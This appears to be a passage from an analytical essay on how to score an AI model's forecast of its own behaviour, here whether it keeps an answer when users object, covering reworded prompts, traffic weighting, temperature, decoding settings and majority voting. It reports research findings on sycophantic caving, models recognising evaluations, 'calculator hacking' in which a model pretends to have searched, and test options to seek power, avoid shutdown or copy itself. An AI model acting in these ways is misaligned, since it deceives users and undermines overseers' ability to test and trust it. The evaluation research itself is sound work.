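An evaluator has to judge which rewordings preserve the situation, and that judgment can determine whether a forecast is scored as accurate. An average of 84% with a standard deviation of 12 points could arise if the model keeps its answer 96% of the time on ten rewordings that only express doubt, and 72% of the time on ten in which the user names a different answer. An evaluator who thinks that naming an answer changes the situation will drop the second ten, find a rate of 96% and call the forecast accurate. Another evaluator, who uses only rewordings in which the user names an answer, will find a rate of 72% and call the same forecast badly wrong.

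At least one published result depended on how the test was worded. The benchmark SycEval reported that models give way more often when an objection comes before their answer than when it comes after. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that of SycEval's two milder objections, only the early one named a rival answer. They added a late objection that also named one. Across five combinations of model and test format, naming an answer raised the rate at which models adopted the user's answer by 14 to 49 points. When both the early and late objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five combinations. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, but the flaw was in the test's wording and would affect any model.

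An evaluator can also make a model look stable by choosing minor edits to the prompt. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that restructuring a prompt's clauses shifted a model's annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points, while swapping in synonyms shifted them by only about 3 points, which could easily be chance.

The objection shows that a keep rate across rewordings is meaningless without a description of the set of rewordings. It isn't a reason to go back to a single wording, because that is also a choice of set, and the narrowest one. Evaluators can fix the rewordings before they see any of the model's responses, so that they can't drop one because its result was embarrassing. Faghih and colleagues used the same wordings for every model on a benchmark, so nobody could tailor the set to a particular model.

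Independent raters can check whether rewordings match the original. Taubenfeld and colleagues kept a scenario only if all three of its annotators confirmed that it tested the statement behind it, which removed 8% of the scenarios. To check the annotators' attention, they also shuffled 100 statements into different scenarios. The annotators rejected 87% of these pairings, and the other 13% happened to fit. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, human annotators agreed with automated judgments of equivalence on 97% to 98% of pairs.

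Raters are less useful where the condition itself is vague. They will probably agree that "Are you sure?" and "Is that definitely correct?" mean the same thing, but not on whether "I'm a chemist, and I don't think that's right" contains a new argument. SycEval's stronger objections include a claim of expertise, a made-up justification and a fake citation. The last two at least look like arguments, so on a natural reading the invented promise doesn't cover them, but it might or might not cover a claim of expertise. The evaluator can report the keep rate with and without the unclear cases to show how much they affect it.

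Reporting the spread and the worst case also limits what the choice of rewordings can hide. If half the rewordings have a rate of 96% and half 72%, the average alone doesn't show the difference, and someone judging the statement as a promise may care mainly about the 72%. Faghih and colleagues found that among pairs of models with nearly equal average success across wordings, about half switched rank depending on whether a model had to succeed on at least one of five wordings or on all five.

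The lowest rate observed across a set of rewordings is partly due to chance. If ten rewordings all have a true rate of 72% and the evaluator draws 50 samples of each, the lowest of the ten results will typically be about 62%. The evaluator should therefore rerun the worst rewording with fresh samples before reporting it. The lowest rate also tends to fall as the set grows, so a worst case from 200 rewordings isn't comparable with one from 20.

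The average gives "Are you sure?" the same weight as a phrasing that hardly any user would choose, so even a carefully checked 84% may not be the rate that users encounter.

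## The view that all of a system's deployments should count

On the broadest view, "I will keep my answer" describes the deployed system, and every conversation in which a user objects without a new argument counts as a run. Common situations carry more weight than rare ones because they come up more often.

This view is most attractive when someone must rely on the system's statement on behalf of other people. A regulator deciding whether a medical chatbot may advise the public has little use for a keep rate from one exchange, or for an average over 20 phrasings that an evaluator made up. Suppose the chatbot says it would not withdraw a correct warning because a patient objected, but it withdraws the warning for one objecting patient in nine. If the regulator approves the chatbot, the product is riskier than the regulator would expect from the statement, even if the chatbot behaved well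 in testing.

### A speaker that many conversations share

If the speaker is a thread, it can't make promises about other people's conversations, so the broadest view needs a speaker that is present in all of them. Chalmers rejects the obvious candidate, the model, as too inconsistent. *Where is the Mind?* proposes a narrower one, the model-persona. A persona here is a stable set of dispositions that can be recognized across conversations, such as the helpful assistant that companies train chat models to be. The speaker is then whatever machinery in a particular model produces its behavior while that persona is active.

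The paper illustrates this with *Pantheon*, a television series in which captors run several copies of an engineer's uploaded mind and wipe each copy's memory every day. The copies know nothing about each other, but they share the engineer's skills, temperament and values, and it seems natural to call all of them by his name. If that is right, one copy's promise might bind the others.

Some evidence suggests that personas correspond to something inside a model. In an experiment that *Where is the Mind?* reviews, researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, and it then gave harmful or hostile answers to half of a set of unrelated questions. Versions trained on secure code gave none. Later work traced such changes to directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits, and researchers have found one for sycophancy. A small change in training could therefore shift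 how readily a model gives way in all its conversations at once.

The choice between model and persona affects which failures count. Users can talk a model out of its assistant persona, for instance by steering it toward a character that claims to be conscious. If the assistant predicted that it would hold firm under pressure and that character gives way, the prediction fails for the model but not, on the model-persona view, for the assistant. A regulator would have good reason to count the failure anyway, because the user still received a bad answer from the same product. A system prompt that only gives the chatbot a new name and a cheerful manner probably doesn't change the speaker on either view. *Where is the Mind?* treats such roles as much shallower than personas, and points out that a helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests.

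The main objection to the model-persona view is that nothing connects the conversations psychologically, and one may contain a belief that another contradicts. The paper leaves open which view is right, but an evaluator can score a forecast about all the conversations without settling the question, because the forecast's accuracy doesn't depend on who made it.

### Weighting each situation by its share of traffic

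Suppose situation i accounts for a share wᵢ of the conversations in which a user pushes back without a new argument, and the model's keep rate in that situation is kᵢ. The overall keep rate is

K = w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + … + wₙkₙ

where the shares add up to 1. In the invented example, the model meets unsupported objections in three situations.

| Situation | Share of traffic | Keep rate | Kept answers per 100 conversations | Failures per 100 conversations |
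|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chats | 70% | 95% | 66.5 | 3.5 |
| Long chats | 25% | 80% | 20.0 | 5.0 |
| Chats with a system prompt that says to keep customers happy | 5% | 40% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| All | 100% | 88.5% | 88.5 | 11.5 |

The 95% forecast is exactly right for short chats, but its squared difference from the overall rate of 88.5% is (0.95 − 0.885)², or 0.0042. Chats with the special system prompt make up 5% of the traffic but 26% of the failures.

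Suppose a large retailer adopts the chatbot, and the shares become 50%, 30% and 20%. The overall keep rate falls to 79.5%, and the squared gap rises to 0.0240, nearly six times its previous value. The model has not changed, and it behaves in each situation as it did before.

The overall rate also depends on whether conversations or objections are counted. If long chats contain three objections on average and the others contain one, half of all objections occur in long chats. Counting objections instead of conversations would lower the overall rate from 88.5% to 85.7%, even if every objection in a given situation has the same keep rate.

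An evaluator with access to the traffic can estimate the overall rate from a random sample, without sorting conversations into situations. With 1,000 conversations and one response to each, the standard error is about 1.0 point. But only about 50 conversations will have the special system prompt, so the estimate of 40% for that group will have a standard error of 7 points. The evaluator could instead draw a third of the sample from each situation and weight the results by the true shares. The overall estimate would be just as precise, and the standard error for the rare group would fall to 2.7 points.

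### Simulating a deployment with real conversations

A company that runs a chatbot can use its own records for this. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a method they developed at OpenAI. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. An unreleased model then writes the next response. GPT-5 Thinking checks these responses for a particular kind of misbehavior, and the share that contains it is the forecast for the new model. After release, the researchers run the same check on the new model's real conversations.

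They applied this to OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and 20 categories of misbehavior, including hateful content and deceiving users about tools. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 since the previous model, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused failures before, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 such cases and the usual test was right in 7.

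The simulation did not clearly beat assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one, which takes much less work. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. It did better where the rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and was closer in 8 of those 11 categories.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real service. This error would hardly affect a Brier score, because the squared gap between the two rates is only about 0.0000001, even though the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. For rare failures,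 it makes more sense to report the ratio between the forecast and the actual rate, as the researchers do.

The researchers were testing their own employer's models. They registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance, then revised them after its release but before looking at the outcomes. They also corrected two errors in the comparison figures after seeing the outcomes. They disclose all of this and don't treat the corrected comparison with the usual test as confirmatory.

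The study didn't ask these models to predict their own behavior, so it provides only the behavior against which a prediction could be scored. To test the invented statement in the same way, an evaluator at the company would collect conversations in which a user objects without giving an argument, cut them off after the objection and sample new responses. Because the conversations reflect real use, the keep rate is already weighted by traffic. Ideally, the conversations should come from the same model, because a new model given an older model's conversations would have to defend an answer it didn't write, and its own answer might have drawn a different objection or none.

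The ChatGPT sample also excludes temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, users who don't share their data for model improvement, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, and every application that developers build on OpenAI's API. Developers write their own system prompts for these applications, and that variety is one of the main reasons for counting all deployments. In the invented example, a sample that missed the 5% of chats with the special system prompt would give an estimated keep rate of 91.1% instead of 88.5%.

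### Evaluators outside the company

Independent evaluators don't have these records, which is a serious weakness if the purpose is to hold a company to what its model says. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. They had each of three models write new responses to 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

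These results are encouraging for such old conversations, but WildChat came from ChatGPT and may be a worse guide to other companies' products. Outside evaluators also usually can't see a model's hidden reasoning, which the checks for some kinds of misbehavior rely on. Without it, the average error in those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference is small enough to be chance. An evaluator testing the invented statement wouldn't need the reasoning, since anyone can see whether a reply keeps the answer. It is harder to find out how common each situation is now, because only the company knows that.

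### Behavior under test and behavior in use

A keep rate measured in a test may not apply to ordinary use if the model can recognize the test. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own conversations and asked whether each was real or came from an evaluation. It classified as evaluations at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of conventional tests and 5.4% of real conversations. In tests designed to reveal misbehavior, the model's reasoning included a mention of being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use.

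For simulated deployments, these measures stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their values for real traffic. This removes an important reason for the model to behave differently, though it may still do so. It also suggests that an evaluator who writes objections by hand should check whether the model can tell them from real ones.

Simulation is harder when a model acts through tools, because an unreleased model that can change live files or send messages could cause the harm the evaluation is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' replies, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a judge shown one real and one simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool replies and read-only network services, the rate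 rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

### One version's statement and the next version's behavior

Companies replace their models every few months but often keep the product's name, so users may remember a statement from a model they can no longer use. The table gives the rates of five kinds of disallowed content that Williams and colleagues measured in real ChatGPT traffic.

| Cases per 100,000 responses | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
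|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

If GPT-5 had accurately forecast its rate for hateful content, the forecast would have been less than a third of GPT-5.1's rate. An accurate forecast of GPT-5's self-harm rate would have remained a good guide for the next two versions. Users can't know in advance which of a model's forecasts will still hold for later versions.

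On the model-persona view, a successor with different weights is a new speaker even if the company trains it to have the same character, so it can't break its predecessor's promise. But the company can break that promise if it has adopted the statement as its own, much as a bank remains bound by a letter after the clerk who signed it has left. In that case, it seems fair to score the company on the successor's behavior. If the statement is treated as a forecast, though, it should be attributed to the version that made it, and an evaluator should ask the new version for its own forecast.

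Williams and colleagues found that the typical category of misbehavior varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Some of the variation within a deployment may reflect changes that OpenAI made to the system prompt, and some may reflect changes in what people used ChatGPT for. An evaluator who reports a traffic-weighted keep rate should therefore give the dates it covers as well as the model's name.

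### Failures too rare to sample

An accurate average can still hide the most important failures. A model might keep its answer in 88.5% of conversations overall but abandon its answer about a drug dose in one conversation in ten million. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including even one such case. The evaluator can sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for this with the traffic weights, but only if they know which conversations are risky.

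Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a way to estimate the risk of an unwanted behavior even if it never occurred in testing. They measure how likely each prompt is to produce the behavior, which they call its elicitation probability. A prompt can have a measurable probability even if it never produced the behavior in the test. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases.

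To do this, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). For many distributions, extreme value theory (the statistics of unusually large values) implies that the score exceeded by one prompt in n rises linearly with ln n once n is large. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing the behavior and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. The line then predicts about 5% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

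They first tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

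Another of their experiments addresses varied deployments more directly. They generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants with different fields and personalities, then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no system prompt in the small test had made the bad option more likely than not. A company would most need a forecast in those cases, because the test has given no warning.

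The same approach could estimate how often the invented model would give way under the worst of its customers' system prompts. It would be more useful still for statements containing "never", because small chances add up. If the n prompts in a deployment have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If a behavior has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in each of 500,000 conversations, the chance that it occurs at least once is 99.3%. But the method assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behavior, as people trying to break a model's safeguards constantly do. Their experiments also used models from 2024 and in most cases predicted deployments of at most 100,000 prompts, far fewer than a popular chatbot receives.

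### Stated preferences and later behavior

The experiments so far measure behavior without asking the model about it. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five unnamed frontier models what they preferred, then tested whether the answers predicted what the models did in separate queries. Their study, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, came from the UK AI Security Institute.

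Each model chose between every pair of 72 entities to which a user might donate money, and its choices were used to rank the entities. The models were then asked, in new conversations, which of two entities the user should donate to. The preference and advice rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

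In another test, the models answered reading questions after being told that correct answers would earn a donation for one of the entities. Two models were slightly more accurate when they liked the entity, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. For one of the two that were more accurate for entities they liked, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. In longer tasks that required web searches or hacking skills, Slama and colleagues found no effect, but with ten entities and five runs per task they could easily have missed a small one.

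The strong result for advice is less surprising because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. The second prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the model to use its own preferences. Still, the statements held in new conversations without any reminder, unlike the sycophancy results in Kocielnik and colleagues' separate sessions. The contrast with the reading questions suggests that the same statement can predict behavior well in one part of a system's traffic and be useless in another. Its traffic-weighted score would depend on how many users want advice and how many want work done.

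*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in three games that set a player's own payoff against the common good. Without special instructions, the preferences that models expressed in dedicated questions suggested more concern for others and the environment than their moves in the games did. Their moves in one game were useful for predicting their moves in another. An evaluator who has records of a system's behavior in similar deployments should probably trust those records over what the system says about itself.

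### Forecasts for each situation

Scoring a model on traffic it has no information about may seem unfair. The invented model has no record of its conversations or of the retailer that has just signed up, yet its forecast scores much worse once the retailer's customers arrive. A good solution is to ask the model for a separate forecast for each situation and have the company supply each situation's share of the traffic. The table gives the expected Brier scores for three ways of forecasting, before and after the change in traffic.

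| Forecast | Shares of 70%, 25% and 5% | Shares of 50%, 30% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% in every situation | 0.1060 | 0.1870 |
| 88.5% in every situation | 0.1018 | 0.1711 |
| 95%, 80% and 40% in the three situations | 0.0853 | 0.1198 |

The separate forecasts have the best score both times. They remain perfectly calibrated after the change, and their score rises only because more of the conversations now involve situations where the model's behavior is hard to predict. The 88.5% forecast was also calibrated at first, but no longer was once the retailer arrived.

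Kocielnik and colleagues used a psychological theory for their questionnaire that favors specific intentions over general traits. That theory also gives some reason to expect better answers to narrower questions. An evaluator would have to test whether a language model can give different and accurate figures for short chats, long chats and chats with a particular system prompt.

Someone must also decide how finely to divide the situations, which brings back the reference class problem. If the divisions are fine enough, each situation is a single exact context, and the evaluator is back to resampling. Users also can't see the system prompt. Someone in a short chat may assume the 95% figure applies, not knowing that the company has told the model to keep customers happy. For a user who can't tell which situation applies, the traffic-weighted 88.5% is still the best available estimate.

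## How temperature, decoding settings and majority voting change the result

Two evaluators can agree on which conversations to count and still get different keep rates from the same model and text if they use different sampling settings. The 92% in the invented exchange assumes a temperature of 1 and no other adjustments. At other settings, the forecast of 95% may be too low, far too high or exactly right.

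### The temperature formula

For every possible next token, a model computes a score called a logit, and the software turns these scores into probabilities. If the vocabulary has n tokens with logits x₁ to xₙ, the probability of token k at temperature T is

pₖ = exp(xₖ/T) / [exp(x₁/T) + exp(x₂/T) + … + exp(xₙ/T)]

In the softmax formula, a temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the logits, so likely tokens get a larger share of the probability, and a temperature above 1 narrows them. Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so the software picks the token with the highest logit.

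Suppose the invented model decides with a single token, "keep" or "change". With only two options, a temperature of T raises the odds to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 1, the odds of keeping the answer are 92 to 8, or 11.5. At 0.5 they become 11.5², or about 132, so the model keeps its answer 99.2% of the time. At 2 they fall to √11.5, or about 3.4, so it keeps its answer 77% of the time. The table also includes a second question, on which the model keeps its answer only 40% of the time at a temperature of 1.

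| Temperature | Keep rate, first question | Squared gap from the 95% forecast | Keep rate, second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.0025 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 0.0018 | 31% |
| 1 | 92% | 0.0009 | 40% |
| 2 | 77% | 0.0316 | 45% |

A lower temperature makes the model's more likely response even more likely, so the model gives in less often on the first question and more often on the second. The 95% forecast for the first question would be exactly right at a temperature of about 0.83.

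### Replies longer than one token

Real replies have many tokens, and temperature acts on each one separately rather than on the decision to keep an answer, so results can be very different from those in the table.

Suppose the model can start its reply with any of 13 words. Twelve lead to a firm reply and have a probability of about 7.7% each. The thirteenth, "You", leads to an apology and has a probability of 8%. The keep rate at a temperature of 1 is again 92%. But "You" is the most likely single word, so at a temperature of 0 the model apologizes every time, and the keep rate is 0%. At temperatures of 0.5 and 2, the keep rate stays close to 92%, because temperature has little effect on probabilities that are nearly equal.

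Reasoning can make a model more sensitive to temperature. Suppose the model works through ten steps before it replies, has a 99.2% chance of getting each one right, and gives way if any step goes wrong. Its keep rate is then about 92% at a temperature of 1. At 2, the chance of getting each step right drops to 91.6% and the keep rate to 42%, compared with 77% in the table. This example is harsher than real reasoning, in which a later step can correct an earlier one.

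All three versions of the model have the same keep rate at a temperature of 1, so an evaluator can't use that rate to predict what will happen at another temperature and has to run the model again.

### Refusals at four temperatures

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how temperature affects refusals. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds (starting values for the random number generator). Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table shows how often a model's five responses to a request did not all get the same label.

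| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

At a temperature of 1, the invented model would give a mixed set of five responses 34% of the time. The figures in the table are lower, which suggests that for most requests one kind of response was nearly certain. In a closer look at Llama 3.1 with a different judge, the instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text. For 89% of those requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agreed, but this happened for none of the requests about self-harm.

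The result also depends on how replies are labeled. Across all 20 combinations of temperature and seed, an average of 24.9% of requests received mixed labels. Counting partial help as a refusal lowers this to 11.4%. An evaluator of the invented promise would have to make a similar choice about replies that neither keep the answer nor change it.

Larsen also tested how often a single response from Llama 3.1 matched the most common label among the five responses. They matched for 98.7% of requests at a temperature of 0 and 90.3% at a temperature of 1. These figures are inflated because the single response was one of the five that determined the most common label. Larsen acknowledges that larger models may behave differently.

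### Why responses still vary at temperature 0

At temperature 0, a model should give the same response to the same text every time. Its keep rate for any one context would then be 0% or 100%, so a forecast of 95% could be accurate only as an average over many contexts. This is why Binder and colleagues used temperature 0 to check single predictions and temperature 1 to test predictions of a distribution.

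Responses vary even at temperature 0. In Larsen's study, Llama 3.1 produced five identical texts for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. Some of the variation in labels came from the model used as a judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1. For nine requests, the judge gave different labels to five identical responses from Qwen 2.5. An evaluator who uses a model to classify replies should therefore record the judge's temperature too.

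Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a blog post from an AI company, traces most of the remaining variation to how busy the server is. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

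The variation arises because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles requests from several users in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. One user's response can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. When Thinking Machines kept the order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. Keeping the order the same increased the time for a test workload from 26 seconds to 42.

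These rounding differences are tiny, so they are most likely to matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. They probably wouldn't change a choice between "keep" at 92% and "change" at 8%, but they might change which of 13 almost equally likely words ranks first. The resulting variation is also a poor substitute for random sampling. A hundred responses may all agree when the server is quiet but differ when it is busy. The confidence intervals described earlier assume independent samples, so they would be misleading here.

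### The case for temperature 1

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, discuss which temperature shows a model's real confidence. Researchers sometimes ask a model the same question many times and treat the share of responses that give an answer as the model's confidence in it. If 95 out of 100 responses name David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club*, they infer that the model is about 95% confident.

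Keeling and Street object that any confidence a model has must be encoded in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The user chooses the temperature, and a lower setting would make the model look more confident without changing its weights. The share of "Fincher" answers therefore can't reliably show how confident the model is.

They make the same objection to two other settings, which restrict which tokens the software may draw. Top-k sampling allows only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. If the invented model chooses between "keep" at 92% and "change" at 8%, a top-p setting of 0.9 excludes "change", so the keep rate becomes 100% even at a temperature of 1.

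Keeling and Street propose using the temperature from the model's training, typically 1, and setting p to 1 so that no token is excluded. The software then draws tokens with the probabilities that training produced, so the user's choices no longer distort the result. They still recommend caution because, even without this distortion, they know of no mechanism that would make a model's confidence show up reliably in how often it gives each answer.

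That doubt is less serious for the invented forecast. The 95% is a claim about how often the model will keep its answer, so an evaluator can check it by counting, without inferring anything about the model's inner states. The objection about temperature still applies, because the evaluator has to choose a temperature for the samples.

Later training weakens the case for using a temperature of 1. A language model first learns to predict text, and training penalizes it more the less probability it gave to the actual next token. After this stage, its probabilities at a temperature of 1 are estimates of how often each token comes next in the training text. Companies then train chat models to produce responses that people prefer. Larsen points out that this training may not explicitly encourage consistent behavior across sampling settings. A 92% chance of a firm reply now reflects which responses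 the company rewarded, and is no longer an estimate of how common firm replies are in any body of text.

A temperature of 1 could still be the natural choice if the company also used it to generate responses during this later training, because the company would then have shaped the model's behavior at that setting. If the company used 0.7, then 0.7 would be the natural choice for the same reason. Keeling and Street's reasoning therefore supports whatever temperature the company used in this later training, which outsiders may not know.

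### The case for the deployed settings

The alternative is to use the settings of the service being evaluated. If a company runs the invented model at a temperature of 0.5 and the one-token calculation holds, users see it give way in about 0.8% of runs. An evaluator who tests it at a temperature of 1 and reports 8% overstates users' failure rate about tenfold.

A user who relies on the 95% figure needs to know how the service behaves, whatever the reason. One objection is that the company could make a forecast true or false overnight by changing the temperature, without changing the model. But a new system prompt or a new group of customers can do the same, and anyone who counts all of a system's deployments already accepts that.

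The deployed settings are better for checking a statement that people will rely on. A temperature of 1 without truncation is more useful for comparing models from different companies or finding out what a round of training changed, because it keeps differences in settings from being mistaken for differences between models.

### Settings that evaluators can't control

Evaluators can't always set the temperature, top-p or top-k. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, a request that sets any of them can return an error with Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. Anthropic removed all three settings from its Python toolkit in August 2026. Some older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, apparently still accept them.

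OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores these settings for Claude Opus 4.7 without returning an error. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says the same happens with Claude Sonnet 5. An evaluator who asks for a temperature of 0 could therefore receive normal responses and publish results for a temperature that the model never used. An evaluator can check for this by drawing 50 responses at the supposed temperature of 0 and comparing how they begin. If the openings vary as much as at the default setting, the request probably had no effect.

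Anthropic's newer models have an effort setting instead, which controls how much a model reasons before it replies. The model samples its reasoning one token at a time, like the rest of the response, so changing the effort could raise or lower the keep rate. Unlike with temperature, no formula predicts the effect of this change, even for a one-token choice.

Watermarks could also affect repeated samples. Anthropic marks text from many of its models with a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that replaces ordinary randomness with choices that someone can later recognize. Raschka, a machine learning writer, explains that a secret key and the preceding tokens determine the random numbers that influence the next token. If identical text always led to identical random numbers, repeated samples would tend to start the same way, and a hundred of them would carry much less information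 than a hundred independent ones. Evaluators who resample a watermarked model would need the provider to confirm that this doesn't happen.

### Asking a model for its temperature

If the keep rate depends on the temperature, a model would need information about its temperature to forecast the rate accurately. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature. It usually replied that it didn't have one, and it sometimes confused the setting with body temperature.

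The model did better when asked to write a sentence about elephants first and then judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and concluded that its temperature was low. At 1.5, it wrote about stampeding hordes and "love hidden in quivering scents", and concluded that it was high.

The model has no direct access to its temperature setting, but Comșa and Shanahan count its report of the temperature as a minimal form of introspection, because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the report. They present the case to clarify the concept, not to measure an ability. They note that the model was sometimes wrong but didn't calculate how often. They chose Gemini Pro 1.0 over the newer Gemini Pro 1.5 because its writing varied more with temperature, which presumably made the task easier.

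A model can't account for the temperature in its forecast unless the question states it. A model that answers "95%" has written hardly any text from which to infer the temperature. Even a long conversation may not help, because the service could use a different setting in the next.

Temperature also affects how much the forecast itself varies. At a temperature of 0, the model might output 95% every time, even if its forecasts would range from 90% to 99% at a temperature of 1.

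### Majority voting

A service can also draw several responses and act on the most common answer. Wang and colleagues introduced this method for language models in 2022 under the name self-consistency, having the model reason through the problem each time before answering. This helps when correct solutions lead to the same answer and mistakes lead to many different ones.

Suppose a service draws five replies to the user's objection, sorts them into those that keep the answer and those that change it, and shows the user a reply from the larger group. If a single reply keeps the answer with probability k, the chance that the service keeps it is

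k⁵ + 5k⁴(1 − k) + 10k³(1 − k)²

With a k of 92%, this comes to 99.5%. With a k of 40%, it comes to only 32%.

| Number of votes | Single-reply keep rate of 92% | Single-reply keep rate of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 40% |
| 3 | 98.2% | 35% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 32% |
| 25 | Over 99.99% | 15% |

Like a low temperature, majority voting amplifies whichever behavior is more common. But voting counts whole replies, while a temperature of 0 picks the most likely token at each step. In the example with 13 possible first words, a majority vote over five replies would keep the answer 99.5% of the time, and a temperature of 0 would never keep it.

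Majority voting can make a forecast look accurate while making the service worse for some users. In the previous section's example, the keep rates were 95% in short chats, 80% in long chats and 40% in chats with the special system prompt. With five votes, they become 99.9%, 94.2% and 31.7%, and the traffic-weighted rate rises from 88.5% to 95.1%, which almost exactly matches the model's forecast of 95%. But customers of the company with the special system prompt get worse service than before, and their chats now account for 69% of all failures instead of 26%.

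These changes reach users only if the service itself uses majority voting. Evaluators sometimes use it just to get a stable result, as Shi and colleagues did when they took the most common of five answers in their announcement games. If an evaluator does the same for 100 exchanges that each have a keep rate of 92%, the model will typically appear to keep its answer in 99 or 100 of them. Users of a service without voting would still see it change its answer about 8 times in 100.

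If users in ten separate conversations each receive a single response, the chance that the model keeps its answer in all ten is 0.92¹⁰, or 43%. If the service takes a five-way majority vote in each conversation, the chance is 96%. An evaluator who draws ten responses and reports that most of them kept the answer learns very little about either case.

A user who can try again may get a response other than the most common one. Larsen looked at 454 combinations of model and request in which at least one of the 20 responses fully complied. In the median case, a user would need an average of two attempts to get such a response. A model that usually refuses can therefore still comply within a few attempts, and a test that records only the majority response would not show this.

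### Settings that a self-prediction should name

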